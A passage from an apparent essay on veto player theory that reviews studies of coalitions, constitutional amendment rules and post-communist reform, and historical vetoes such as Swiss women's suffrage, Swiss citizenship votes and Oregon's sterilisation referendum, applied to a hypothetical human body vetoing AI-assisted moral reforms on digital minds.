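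Angelova, Bäck and colleagues (2017) ran a much larger test in *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe*. They read more than 1,000 country reports by the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm, and over 200 by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In these they found about 5,600 reforms of social, labour, economic and tax policy in 13 countries over 20 years. They counted only specific measures, such as a new five-day qualifying period for unemployment benefit, and not vague reports that a government had begun to fight unemployment. They measured each party's position from its election manifestos and estimated the status quo as the average position of the governments of the previous four years.

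Countries adopted an average of 17.7 reforms a year. The table gives the estimated effect of each condition on that number, holding the others constant. One unit is slightly less than the average distance between the most extreme parties in a government.

| Condition | Change in reforms per year | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The economy shrinks over the year | +3.4 | 1.1 to 5.7 |
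| The government is one unit further from its predecessors | +1.9 | 0.7 to 3.1 |
| The parties are one unit further apart, in a government that needs all of them for its majority | −1.7 | −2.7 to −0.8 |
| The parties are one unit further apart, in any other government | +0.5 | −0.7 to 1.7 |

When Angelova and colleagues pooled all governments, the distance between the parties had no detectable effect on the number of reforms. They found the predicted effect only in minimal winning cabinets, coalitions that would lose their majority if any party left. In these, the expected number of reforms fell from about 21 a year when the parties agreed to about 14 when they were as far apart as any in the sample. Tsebelis's own study had also found a significant effect only in minimal winning cabinets.

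The likely reason is that a party can belong to a government without having a veto. An oversized coalition has more parties than it needs for a majority, so the others can outvote one of them. A minority government, by contrast, needs votes from opposition parties, which the count leaves out. In an Italian study that Angelova and colleagues cite, counting the opposition parties that supported a minority government considerably improved the model's predictions.

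An unassisted body could end up like a surplus party, whose votes nobody needs. If the assisted body could call a referendum or override a refusal, the constitution would still list the unassisted body as a veto player, but its objections might have as little effect as a surplus party's. A study comparing societies with and without such bodies would then find no difference, but that result would not be evidence about a veto that nobody could bypass.

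Even in the best version of the model, including party distance, with separate effects for the two kinds of government, raises the share of variation explained only from about 30 to 31 per cent. The gain may be small partly because the researchers counted every measure in a package separately, so a minor change to benefits could weigh as much as a major one. Vetoes seem to affect large changes more. In American research that Tsebelis cites, a president and Congress from different parties passed about 30 per cent fewer landmark laws than when one party controlled both, about as many laws of lesser importance, and more trivial ones. An unassisted body might therefore approve many minor moral reforms and still block most of the important ones.

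Other tests give mixed results. *Constraining Ministerial Power* (2009), which covers unemployment insurance and job protection in 20 rich democracies between 1973 and 2000, finds that veto players limit how far ministers can pursue their parties' goals. But a study of Irish bills found only a marginal effect, and a study of 52 international labour conventions in 17 democracies found none.

### Who holds a veto and what they want

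Besides sample size, Ganghof criticizes the choices researchers make. They have to decide which actors count as veto players, whether different kinds of veto player are comparable, and what each of them wants. If they make these decisions after seeing the results, they can explain almost anything. He notes that published indices include from two to ten types of veto player and rank countries quite differently, so at least one index will probably correlate with whatever a researcher studies.

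Measuring preferences is the hardest part of testing the theory. Ganghof distinguishes the outcomes people want from the policies they support to achieve them. Expert ratings and manifestos mostly reveal general aims, whereas a veto depends on views about a particular bill. He therefore doubts that Tsebelis's test could have refuted the theory. If the results had contradicted it, most researchers would have blamed the crude left–right ratings, so the supportive results are only weak evidence for it.

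German tax law shows how the two kinds of preference can differ. Judges and politicians agreed in principle that the state should tax different kinds of income equally. But politicians also had to consider budgets and elections, while the constitutional court had to decide which exceptions were legally defensible. The court became a crucial veto player, although a survey of basic values would have found little disagreement. Similarly, an assisted and an unassisted body might both want to prevent suffering but disagree about a law on digital minds because only one of them had seen the advisers' forecasts. Comparing their moral values would predict too few vetoes.

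Changes in belief can also make vetoes irrelevant. After the United States cut its tax rates in 1986, other rich countries followed, and one study found smaller cuts where governments had more than one veto player. Ganghof objects that the American reform changed what finance ministers on both the left and the right considered a sensible tax rate. If views converged across countries, they probably converged within countries too. In Australia, a Labor government made large cuts although the Senate could have blocked them. Public debate shaped by AI could similarly remove disagreement between the assisted and unassisted bodies.

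Ganghof also questions the assumption that veto players accept any improvement on the status quo. An opposition party may refuse a bill it mildly prefers because the government would get the credit. He expresses this as a "sacrifice ratio", which is the largest distance from its ideal that a player will accept divided by the distance from its ideal to the status quo. In Tsebelis's theory the ratio is 1. In the earlier invented example, the unassisted body with its ideal at 4 accepted anything up to 8. If its ratio were 0.6, it would accept nothing above 6.4. Its members do not face elections, but they might still refuse small improvements to show their independence or to avoid blame for an unpopular compromise.

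Researchers have answered some of these criticisms. Tsebelis defends counting every party in a government by arguing that a coalition that ignores a partner, even one whose votes it does not need, suffers politically and may collapse. He also argues that minority governments usually stand near the centre and can choose between allies to their left and right. Angelova and colleagues' results support the critics on this point because they differ by type of government. Their sample is far larger than Tsebelis's, and they use manifestos, which, unlike fixed ratings, reflect changes in a party's position. But manifestos state general aims better than they predict votes on a specific bill, so that part of Ganghof's objection still holds.

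### Rules for changing constitutions

Constitutional amendments avoid some of these difficulties because the constitution itself names the bodies that must agree. In *Constitutional Rigidity Matters* (2021), Tsebelis built an index of how hard the rules make it to amend the constitution in 94 democracies, and his 2025 book extends it to 103.

The index adds up the share of votes required from each elected body. Greece requires three-fifths of one parliament and then, after an election, half of the next, which gives 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. Germany requires two-thirds in both chambers. Because the chambers have similar party compositions, Tsebelis multiplies two-thirds by 1 plus a measure of the difference between them, rather than counting both in full. This gives 0.85. A minor hurdle, such as a minimum attendance rule, adds 0.01, and an alternative route to amendment subtracts 0.01.

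Scores range from 0.5 to 1.51 and average 0.88. The average country amends its constitution about once every four years, and countries with higher scores do so less often. By Tsebelis's figures, adding a referendum requirement would mean roughly one fewer amendment every eight years. The average country makes just over two in that time.

Rigidity accounts for only about a tenth of the differences in how often countries amend their constitutions. Tsebelis expected a weak relationship because, in his theory, a small core is necessary for frequent significant amendments but not sufficient. A country with strict rules will rarely make such amendments, while one with easy rules may make many or hardly any, depending on whether its politicians want to.

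To test this, Tsebelis asked experts to classify amendments as fundamental, significant or minor, and rated them himself for countries where no expert replied. He then estimated how constitutional rigidity affects the average frequency of amendments and the spread between countries. For amendments of all kinds, rigid rules reduced the average but had no clear effect on the spread. For fundamental amendments, the effect on the spread was very strong, while the effect on the average, tested alone, fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Part of this pattern is probably automatic. Fundamental amendments are rare and a country cannot make fewer than zero, so the countries that make the fewest will also differ least from one another.

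Tsebelis's conclusion contradicts earlier work by Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, who examined 790 past and present constitutions and found that amendment rules made no significant difference to how often they were amended. They instead explained amendments by a country's "amendment culture", measured by how often it had amended its previous constitution. Tsebelis replies that this uses past amendments to explain present ones, which hides the effect of the rules, and that the sample includes dictatorships, which may ignore their constitutions. Both points are reasonable, but his own analysis does not control for other differences between countries. A society that dislikes constitutional change may write strict rules, and would have made few amendments even under easy ones.

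The index also leaves out the actors' preferences. Tsebelis acknowledges that a referendum adds to a country's score even if the voters would approve everything that parliament approves. An unassisted body that voted by simple majority would likewise add 0.5 to the index whether it agreed with the assisted body on everything or opposed every change. Researchers can use the index to estimate how much an additional approval slows change in an average country, but not to tell which of these two bodies a society has created.

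### When more vetoes go with more reform

The best-known result against the usual prediction comes from *The Role of Veto Players in Economic Reform* (Gehlbach and Malesky, 2007), which studied 24 countries in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union after the collapse of communism. It used a development bank's yearly scores for economic reform, rescaled to run from 0 (an unreformed socialist economy) to 100, and a widely used index of how many political bodies outside the executive could block change.

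In countries that had hardly begun to reform, more veto players were associated with faster change. An increase of one standard deviation in their number added about two points a year, compared with an average change of 3.8. The effect disappeared at a score between 43 and 51, depending on the version of the model, and was negative above that. At a score of 80, the estimates imply that the same increase reduced yearly change by 1.1 to 1.5 points.

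Their explanation is that a new veto player can bring agenda-setting power with it. Suppose a single chamber decides on protection for digital minds, with its ideal at 6 and the status quo at 0. It adopts 6. Suppose instead that, from the same status quo, a second chamber with its ideal at 10 also has a veto and the right to make proposals. It proposes 10, and the first chamber accepts because 10 is closer to 6 than 0 is. Adding a veto player has increased the change from 6 units to 10. Tsebelis's proposition still holds, because the winset runs from 0 to 12 in both cases and the new proposer picks a point within it that is further from the status quo.

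If the status quo is 8, the two chambers block each other, so adding the second prevents the move down to 6 that the first would have made alone. More vetoes can therefore go with more change only if all the veto players want to move in the same direction and the one that can propose wants to move furthest.

Most politicians in the early 1990s agreed that the socialist economy could not continue, though they disagreed about how far to go. That agreement broke down once the popular reforms were complete. Gehlbach and Malesky therefore expected the effect to turn negative sooner for contested reforms, such as those that threatened jobs or the profits of people who had gained from earlier reforms. The table gives the turning points implied by their estimates.

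| Reform | Score above which more veto players go with less change |
|---|---|
| Privatising shops and small services | 83 |
| Opening up trade | 72 |
| Reforming banks | 44 |
| Restructuring enterprises | 40 |
| Regulating other financial firms | 10 |

The ordering fits their explanation, although three other reforms, including price liberalisation, showed no clear pattern. The main result held when they used two other measures of veto players and controlled for wealth, distance from the West, war and the level of democracy. But they did not directly observe who set the agenda or whether the veto players agreed. They inferred agreement from how little a country had reformed, and something else about early reformers could explain the results.

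In the published version, *The Contribution of Veto Players to Economic Reform* (2010), Gehlbach and Malesky gave a different explanation, in which veto players weaken special interests that prefer inefficient reforms. The political scientist Joel Hellman had described such interests in *Winners Take All*. The people who profited most from the first reforms often tried to stop the next ones, because their profits depended on an economy stuck halfway between plan and market. They can capture a government more easily when it doesn't need anyone else's consent to act.

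An unassisted veto would not produce the agenda-setting effect, because the unassisted body could only accept or reject what the assisted body proposed. The effect would appear only if the unassisted body could make proposals and wanted more change than the assisted body did. The special-interest effect, however, does not obviously depend on who proposes. A firm that rents out digital minds might steer the assisted body towards a weak law that protected its business. If the unassisted body refused such laws, the firm would have less to gain from steering, and a better law might be more likely to pass. But if the unassisted body's members preferred the weak law to no law, they would approve it.

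Research on American states suggests that rivalry between veto players can also speed up reform. *Divided we reform?* finds that between 1978 and 2010 a state was around 25 per cent more likely to adopt a welfare reform when different parties controlled its government. Its case studies suggest that the governor and the two chambers competed over policy. Such competition would again require a veto holder that could make its own proposals.

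### Distance and pressure

These results make it hard to predict anything from the existence of a veto alone. In the European data, a recession added about as many reforms as moving necessary coalition partners two units closer together would have. Two units is nearly twice the average distance between a government's extremes. Circumstances that make everyone want change can matter as much as the disagreement that obstructs it.

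Until the mid-1980s, the European Union's member states normally took decisions unanimously, so each government had a veto. Under the Single European Act they began to decide by qualified majority. Tsebelis notes that they passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market within five years, which he attributes to the reduction in veto players. However, the governments gave up their vetoes partly because they already wanted the market, so the rule change coincided with pressure for reform.

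Moral reform may lack this pressure. A recession moves governments because it hurts voters, whereas the suffering of digital minds would hurt no member of either body. If the owners of digital minds also benefited from the present arrangement, even a moderate distance between the two bodies might stop reform. Reform would be harder to stop if it relieved a harm the members felt themselves.

The figures for coalitions could understate the effect of an unassisted veto for another reason. Parties choose their partners and usually avoid those they could not agree with on anything. They can also trade a concession on taxes for one on pensions, and they want to stay in office together. Society would set up the unassisted body because it might disagree with the assisted one, and its members would not lose office by refusing. The fall from 21 reforms to 14 in divided coalitions is therefore probably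 smaller than the fall that an unassisted body with distant views would cause.

Surviving vetoes are also an unrepresentative sample. Ganghof and Eppner (2016) point out that Denmark, Finland and Sweden abolished institutional vetoes, such as those of upper houses, while Australia and Germany kept theirs. If societies tend to abolish the most obstructive vetoes, statistics on the rest will make vetoes look more harmless than they are. An unassisted body that could not be abolished without its own consent would not be subject to this selection.

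Tsebelis's argument that vetoes give judges more freedom also has some statistical support. He cites a study of the Italian constitutional court from 1956 to 1992, which found that the court challenged laws more often when the parties needed for a constitutional amendment were further apart and the core was larger. Counting formal amendments would miss any changes that judges, or AI systems applying a moral rule, made through interpretation.

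### Counting changes without judging them

All these studies count laws, reforms or amendments, but none separates the changes people would endorse after reflection from the ones they would regret. When divided coalitions pass a third fewer reforms, the reforms they don't pass may be mistakes, improvements or both. The scores for post-communist reform come closer to measuring whether a change was good, since they treat a market economy as the goal, but Gehlbach and Malesky used only the size of each year's change, not its direction.

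Whether people keep a change is some evidence of its quality, but that evidence is weakest in the societies with the most vetoes. Gehlbach and Malesky found in 2010 that reforms are less likely to be reversed where there are several veto players. A reform in such a country may survive because people came to value it, or because one veto player now blocks its repeal.

The evidence from financial markets is clearer. In *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (2012), Felipe Csaszar examined more than 150,000 stock-buying decisions by 609 mutual funds with different decision procedures. Funds that required more agreement approved fewer purchases. They bought fewer stocks that did badly, but they also passed over more that did well. This matches the trade-off between the two errors that Sah and Stiglitz had derived for hierarchies.

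The finding makes it likely that an unassisted veto would also reduce both kinds of change. It doesn't show how large one reduction would be relative to the other on moral questions, where there is no later price to show which refusals were mistakes.

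## Historical cases: vetoes on moral questions

Single cases, unlike counts of laws and amendments, let us judge whether a change was good, at least where later generations have made up their minds. Many societies have let ordinary voters, or one official, accept or refuse moral reforms that legislators or doctors had prepared, just as an unassisted body could accept or refuse proposals written by others.

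### Votes for women in Switzerland

Swiss men gained general voting rights in 1848 and Swiss women in 1971. Including women required a constitutional amendment, which needed a majority of voters and majorities in most cantons (the Swiss states), according to Le News' *Swiss women granted right to vote 50 years ago* (2021). Only men could vote on the amendment.

The Swiss government proposed women's suffrage in 1957, and both chambers of parliament approved it in 1958. On 1 February 1959, voters rejected it by 654,939 to 323,727, according to the Swiss Parliament's history of the campaign. Only the cantons of Vaud, Geneva and Neuchâtel had majorities in favour. On 7 February 1971, 65.7 per cent voted yes, according to the Library of Congress' *50 Years of Women's Suffrage in Switzerland* (2021). Later that year, the president of the upper chamber called the reform "a belated act of justice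 and wisdom".

The veto accounts directly for those twelve years, but it is harder to say how much of the earlier delay it caused. By 1959, German women had been voting for four decades. The Swiss government received two parliamentary motions on women's suffrage in 1918 and did not act on them. In 1929, campaigners presented a petition with almost 250,000 signatures. The Swiss Federal Archives note that parliament backed it but the government did not pursue it. Voters had not yet rejected women's suffrage at the federal level, so the government, as agenda setter, caused this delay.

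However, the government may have held back because it expected to lose. Between 1946 and 1951, eight cantons rejected women's suffrage, and in 1951 the government reported that a federal vote would be premature. As in Miller's model, the veto may have delayed the change before anyone used it.

Support almost doubled between 1959 and 1971, and the replacement of older men by younger ones probably cannot explain all of the increase. If men vote for about fifty years, 24 per cent of the electorate changes in twelve. Even if every man who left had voted no and every newcomer voted yes, support would have risen only from 33 to 57 per cent. At least another 8 or 9 men in every hundred must have changed their minds, unless a very different group turned out in 1971. These changes of mind count against the freezing view, which predicts that veto holders keep their positions.

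They may have changed their position partly because they could see the reform in practice. Vaud, Geneva and Neuchâtel had rejected women's suffrage between 1946 and 1951, but they introduced it for cantonal affairs after the 1959 vote, and Basel-Stadt followed in 1966. Slotwinski and Stutzer (2019) count about sixty cantonal votes on women's suffrage between 1919 and 1971, in addition to the two federal votes. Outside pressure also helped. In 1968 the government considered signing the European Convention on Human Rights without the clause on women's political rights, and the protests that followed led it to call the second federal vote.

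The men of Appenzell Innerrhoden, who held a veto over women's right to vote in the canton, never gave way. The Federal Court ended the exclusion in 1990 by interpreting the canton's constitution to include women. The lawyer Emilie Kempin-Spyri had made a similar argument in 1886, claiming that "Swiss" included women where the federal constitution called all Swiss equal before the law. According to Horizons' *Democratic participation doesn’t always promote equality* (2026), the courts dismissed her reading as "something as novel as it is bold".

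In other countries, parliaments gave women the vote, but in Switzerland male voters had to agree to share their own privilege, as Swissinfo points out. In *Explaining a Paradox of Democracy*, Koukal and Eichenberger (2017) used data on the votes men held about women's suffrage to test whether direct democracy caused the Swiss delay. They found that strong local direct democracy made men keener to give women the vote, but also meant that men gave up more power by doing so, since a man who votes several times a year on taxes and schools has more power to share than one who elects a parliament every few years. Either effect could prevail, depending on the conditions of the vote.

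### Applications for Swiss citizenship

Residents of most Swiss municipalities used to vote on whether individual foreigners could become citizens. Applicants needed at least twelve years' residence and had to pass federal, cantonal and local checks before the vote, so voters held the last veto over people officials had already examined.

In a 2008 poll, 88 per cent of voters said that country of origin should make no difference to citizenship decisions, according to Washington Monthly's *Xenophobia and Citizenship in Switzerland* (2013). But the political scientists Jens Hainmueller and Dominik Hangartner studied municipalities that had voted by secret ballot, and reported in *Who Gets a Swiss Passport?* (2013) that origin affected the result more than any other characteristic of the applicant. People from the former Yugoslavia or Turkey received a share of "no" votes about 40 per cent higher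 than that of similar applicants from northern or western Europe. Language skills and integration, which the law did allow voters to consider, had almost no effect.

In 2003, the Swiss Federal Court ruled against secret ballots on citizenship applications. Rejected applicants had a right to appeal, so whoever rejected them had to give reasons, and secret voters could not. This ruling, another in 2004 and new cantonal laws forced about 600 municipalities to hand the decision to their elected councils. *Does Direct Democracy Hurt Immigrant Minorities?*, a 2019 study of about 1,400 municipalities by Hainmueller and Hangartner, used the switch as a natural experiment.

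When citizens decided, about 2 per cent of eligible foreigners became Swiss each year. The switch to councils raised the rate by 1.2 percentage points, or about 60 per cent, and the effect grew over the following three years. Hainmueller and Hangartner estimate that around 12,000 more people gained citizenship in five years because of the switch.

Several checks support the claim that the switch caused the rise. Applications took three to five years to reach a vote, so applicants could not have timed them to benefit. The municipalities that switched had shown no unusual trend in the five years before. Naturalisations of people married to Swiss citizens, which a federal office decides, did not change.

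The councillors probably had much the same opinions as the voters who elected them, and voters had received plenty of information about the applicants. Hainmueller and Hangartner think the main difference was accountability, because councillors had to state reasons that a court could review. The gains went mostly to applicants from Yugoslavia and Turkey, and were largest where the anti-immigration Swiss People's Party was strongest. Successful appeals led councils to approve more people the next year, but had no such effect on voters. Of 37 municipal secretaries who offered an explanation, 25 said the duty to justify a rejection played a major role.

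Open discussion helped applicants much less than the switch to councils did. The switch raised naturalisation by 72 per cent in municipalities where citizens had met, often questioned the applicants in person, and voted by a show of hands, and by 80 per cent where they had voted in secret at polling stations.

An unassisted body that votes in secret would have the same freedom as these voters. Its members might sincerely hold that suffering matters wherever it occurs and still reject every proposal to protect digital minds. Requiring written reasons and having human judges review them would make that harder. But Swiss law listed reasons voters and councillors could not use, such as origin or religion, and nobody has agreed on such a list for moral questions. The judges could at least check whether a refusal contradicts principles the body has adopted.

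### Marriage, divorce and abortion

Slovenia's parliament opened marriage to same-sex couples in March 2015, but opponents forced a referendum and voters rejected the law that December. In 2022 the country's constitutional court ruled that excluding same-sex couples from marriage was discriminatory, and parliament changed the law. Swiss voters held the same kind of veto in 2021, after opponents of a similar law collected enough signatures to force a referendum, but the voters approved the law. As spatial theory predicts, we can infer little about the outcome from the existence of a veto without knowing its holders' preferences.

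The Irish constitution requires a referendum for every amendment. Irish voters refused to allow divorce in 1986 and accepted it in 1995. They accepted same-sex marriage in 2015, and in 2018 they removed a ban on abortion that an earlier electorate had added to the constitution in 1983. The voters' veto had protected the ban until then, because parliament could not repeal it alone.

Before the Irish votes of 2015 and 2018, the government convened assemblies that included randomly chosen citizens. The assemblies heard experts and recommended the changes, much as an AI-assisted body would, and the electorate then accepted or refused them. Voters may have trusted the recommendations more because they came partly from people like themselves. But public opinion had been moving in the same direction for years, so the assemblies might have made little difference.

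Few people in these countries would now say that refusing divorce or same-sex marriage prevented harm. But many people still consider abortion gravely wrong, and they would say that Ireland's voters blocked a harmful change for 35 years and then allowed it.

### Sterilisation in Oregon

In the early twentieth century, many American doctors and politicians believed that crime, mental illness and low intelligence were largely hereditary, and that the state should stop some people from having children. In Oregon the chief advocate was Bethenia Owens-Adair, a physician who also campaigned for women's suffrage. Four veto holders blocked her proposals at one time or another, but Oregon still sterilised more than 2,600 people.

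Oregon's legislature passed a sterilisation bill in 1909, and Governor George Chamberlain vetoed it. He objected that it did too little to protect mentally sound people and that superintendents of institutions could easily abuse their power, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Oregon State Board of Eugenics*. In 1911 a new bill failed in the state senate by 16 votes to 14. In 1913 both chambers passed another, and a new governor, Oswald West, signed it.

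Nine citizens of Portland then formed the Anti-Sterilization League. Freeman's *Oregon Anti-Sterilization League* describes how they collected the 6,300 signatures needed to put the law to a popular vote. Their main speaker, Lora Little, was an alternative healer who distrusted doctors. According to an account by the University of Vermont, the League argued that the law was too broad and that nobody had shown sterilisation to be effective or necessary, and pointed to Australia as a former penal colony that had turned out well.

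In 1913, Oregon voters rejected a sterilisation law by 53,319 to 41,767. The ballot described it as allowing the Board of Health to order "such surgical operations as the Board shall adjudge" on habitual criminals, "moral degenerates" and "sexual perverts", according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Measure Nos. 304-305, Sterilization of Criminals Referendum (1913)*. Oregon repealed its last sterilisation law in 1983, and a governor has since apologised for the programme, so by present standards the voters were right.

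They blocked the law for less than four years. In 1917, the new governor told the legislature that reproduction by "the mentally unfit" was "absolutely wrong", and the superintendent of the state mental hospital invited legislators there for a talk on sterilisation. Brockley (1991) reports in *Doctors, Deviants, and Defectives* that opponents reminded their colleagues of the popular vote, but the House passed a new bill by 37 to 18 and the Senate agreed. The League tried to force another referendum, but Little had moved on to other causes and the attempt failed.

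The 1913 vote may have improved the proposal. The 1917 law gave inmates fifteen days to appeal, a trial, and a lawyer if they could not afford one. But a 1919 law treated being in a mental institution as sufficient initial evidence that a person's children would inherit a defect, so an appeal had almost no chance. Voters had been able to reject the earlier proposal, but they had no say in how officials interpreted the 1917 law. Its sponsor had said that it did not provide for "physical disfigurement", but the board that carried it out decided that sterilisation could include castration, and 14 of the first 21 operations it ordered were castrations.

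A county court struck the laws down in 1921. The legislature passed a revised law in 1923, which remained in force, with amendments, for sixty years. Because supporters could try again after each defeat, opponents had to win every time to keep such a law from passing.

By a rough estimate, the vetoes protected perhaps 200 to 300 people from sterilisation. The board carried out 148 sterilisations between 1917 and 1923, and for part of that time it had no valid law to act on. The estimate assumes it would have worked at that pace during the eight years between Chamberlain's veto and the 1917 law. Some of the people protected may have been sterilised later anyway. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia puts the number sterilised from 1917 to 1981 at more than 2,600.

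The League's veto was also weaker than the one proposed for an unassisted body, because it could be used only if somebody gathered signatures, and that depended on one energetic campaigner. A body that must approve every proposal before it takes effect would have had to consider the 1917 law even without her.

Oregon also complicates the Swiss lesson about giving reasons. Oregon's voters did not have to justify their votes, and opponents' reasons in 1913 ranged from religious objections to doubts about the science and fears for inmates' rights. A panel of doctors and judges reviewing those reasons might well have overruled the voters. In 1927 the United States Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilisation in a case from Virginia. A duty to give reasons helps when reviewers have better standards and can correct voters' prejudices, but it removes a safeguard when the reviewers support the mistaken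 policy that voters would have blocked.

### The same voters on other questions

Because one good refusal could be luck, it helps to look at Oregon, where voters have decided hundreds of proposals. The Oregon Secretary of State's *Initiative, Referendum and Recall* gives the official totals.

Women's suffrage was on the Oregon ballot in 1884, 1900, 1906, 1908, 1910 and 1912, according to the Oregon Secretary of State's *Origins of the Woman Suffrage Movement in Oregon*. Male voters rejected it five times over 26 years before approving it in 1912. The table gives the last four votes.

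| Year | Proposal | Yes | No | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | Equal suffrage | 36,902 | 47,075 | 44% |
| 1908 | Equal suffrage | 36,858 | 58,670 | 39% |
| 1910 | Votes for women who paid taxes | 35,270 | 59,065 | 37% |
| 1912 | Equal suffrage | 61,265 | 57,104 | 52% |

Support fell from one vote to the next until it jumped in 1912. Opponents used the earlier defeats as an argument for rejecting the amendment again, and that year's official case against it opened with its "repeated and emphatic defeat", as the Oregon Secretary of State records. The narrower proposal of 1910 did no better than full suffrage had, although on a simple spatial model it should have, because it was a smaller step from the status quo. Perhaps some supporters of equality disliked a right to vote that depended on property.

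The number of men voting no hardly changed between 1910 and 1912, while the yes vote grew by about 26,000 and the total vote by about 24,000. The amendment may therefore have passed because more supporters turned out in a presidential election year, rather than because opponents changed their minds. The totals alone are not enough to tell, but the Swiss result of 1971 is better evidence that voters changed their minds.

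The electorate that rejected sterilisation a year later included women for the first time. Newspapers credited the defeat to them, which Brockley finds surprising because women had been prominent supporters of the law. She suggests that these activists did not represent ordinary women. If the newspapers were right, voters blocked a harmful law in 1913 partly because they had finally approved women's suffrage in 1912.

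Some of the other refusals were less creditable. In 1916 Oregon's legislature proposed removing a clause in the state constitution that barred Black people from voting. The federal constitution had already made the clause unenforceable, but voters kept it by 100,701 to 100,027. They removed it in 1927 by 69,373 to 41,887.

On the same day in 1916, they rejected an initiative against compulsory vaccination, Lora Little's new cause, by only 374 votes out of almost 200,000. Distrust of medical authority had helped to defeat sterilisation, and similar distrust very nearly ended a useful public health measure. The margins, 56 to 44 per cent against sterilisation and almost exactly even on vaccination, suggest that voters had only a modest ability to tell good medical proposals from bad ones. But four years later, a second initiative against compulsory vaccination lost by two to one.

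The list also includes harmful or doubtful proposals that voters rejected and are now largely forgotten. In 1912 they rejected a ban on boycotts and pickets (60,560 to 49,826) and a law requiring a permit to use streets and parks in larger cities (62,532 to 48,987). In 1921 they rejected the legislature's bill for medical examinations before marriage (65,793 to 56,858). Many Oregonians had regarded an earlier law of that kind as eugenic.

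Capital punishment is harder to judge. Voters refused to abolish it in 1912, abolished it in 1914 by a majority of 157, and restored it in 1920 by 81,756 to 64,589. If the test of progress is whether people keep a change after living with it, abolition failed. Most opponents of the death penalty would reply that six years was too short, or that the voters were wrong. People can therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about which of the three decisions was the mistake.

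### The liberum veto

Chamberlain alone held the veto in 1909, but he had to give his reasons, and later legislators could take some account of them. The liberum veto in the parliament of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth was much more powerful, because it let any deputy end a session and cancel everything it had passed.

Defenders of the liberum veto in Poland-Lithuania saw it as protection against an overbearing king or majority. Foreign powers realised they could paralyse the state by paying one deputy, and in the eighteenth century many sessions broke up without passing anything. Reformers abolished the veto in the constitution of 1791, but by 1795 the country's neighbours had divided all of it among themselves. If every member of a body working without AI assistance had such a veto, a firm that wanted to keep digital minds unprotected would need to steer only one member.

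### Judging by today's values

Whether a refusal seems good or bad depends on the values of whoever is looking back. A historian writing in 1928, a year after the Supreme Court's decision on sterilisation, could have cited Oregon's 1913 vote as a case of popular ignorance holding back science. The same vote now counts as one of the best examples of a protective veto. Today's verdict is probably more reliable, because people have since heard from those whom the state sterilised. But a later generation might revise other verdicts that look secure today.

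A veto can also influence the values by which people later judge it. If a body blocks a reform for two centuries, people grow up with the status quo, and few may regret the refusal. The Swiss had a corrective, because women could vote in every neighbouring country of any size, and the European Convention made the difference embarrassing. Humanity as a whole has no neighbours, so if a single unassisted body had a veto over everyone's moral conclusions, it could make a mistake with no outside example to help people notice it. That is a reason to let some communities adopt a reform that the body has refused for the whole, as Geneva, Vaud and Neuchâtel did with women's suffrage.

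### Which refusals people remember

Known cases are also a biased sample, because vetoes that delayed good reforms are better remembered than vetoes that permanently stopped harmful proposals. Supporters of a delayed reform celebrate its anniversaries once it passes, but a proposal that never passes usually leaves only a line in an official list. Oregon's 1913 vote is well known mainly because the state went on to sterilise people anyway.

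To use invented figures, if a body blocked 50 good changes and 50 harmful ones, and historians remembered 40 of the good and 5 of the harmful, 89 per cent of its remembered vetoes would be mistakes. The cases here are skewed the same way, because the suffrage and marriage votes are easier to find than the 1912 vote on pickets. They don't justify confidence that vetoes block more good than harm.

Official lists have their own selection bias. Since 1902, petitioners have forced popular votes on 66 laws that Oregon's legislature had passed, and voters have rejected 42 of them. That rejection rate can't be generalized to all laws, because opponents gather signatures only when they think they can win. Voters approved 256 of the 439 measures that the legislature itself referred to them.

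A list of refusals also doesn't show what would have happened without the veto. Hainmueller and Hangartner make this criticism of most research on minorities and direct democracy, which counts how often minorities lose popular votes. They quote a reviewer who pointed out that legislatures passed almost all the laws that segregated the American South, and that elected politicians interned Japanese Americans during the Second World War. Among the cases here, only the Swiss citizenship study has a proper comparison, since the same municipalities decided the same kind of application under both systems. It found that the popular veto did substantial harm on one question. Nobody has estimated as carefully how many harmful changes such vetoes prevent.

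### Veto holders with something to lose

Swiss and Oregonian men were voting on whether to share their own power. After Oregon let women vote, the number of voters roughly doubled, as the Oregon Secretary of State notes, so each man's vote counted for about half as much. The voters who rejected sterilisation gave up nothing by protecting the inmates of state institutions. This suggests that veto holders judge best when they have little to lose from the decision, though the evidence is weak. Slovenian voters stood to lose nothing tangible from same-sex marriage and still rejected it, and Swiss voters gave up very little by admitting one more citizen.

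This pattern matters for digital minds because an unassisted body would consist entirely of humans. Members who owned digital minds would lose income if the minds gained protection. If the minds also gained votes, as Bentham's Bulldog suggests they might, every human member would lose far more power than Swiss men did when women gained the vote. With nine digital voters for each human one, a human vote would carry a tenth of its former weight. On Koukal and Eichenberger's account, people who want to share power may still refuse if they would lose too much of it.

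Reformers could respond by proposing protections separately from political power. Proposal A would ban torture and grant a right to be switched off, but it would take no political influence from anyone. Human veto holders might judge it more fairly than a proposal for digital suffrage, just as male legislators passed laws to protect women long before giving them the vote. Proposal A would still impose costs on owners, but the body could bar them from voting on it, as courts exclude judges with a financial interest in a case.

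No such rule can remove the interest that all humans share. Horizons describes the Swiss system as a democratic paradox, in which people who already have rights decide whether to extend them to others who have no say. Switzerland resolved the paradox for women by giving them the vote. An unassisted body cannot admit digital minds in the same way, because it would no longer consist of humans deliberating without AI.
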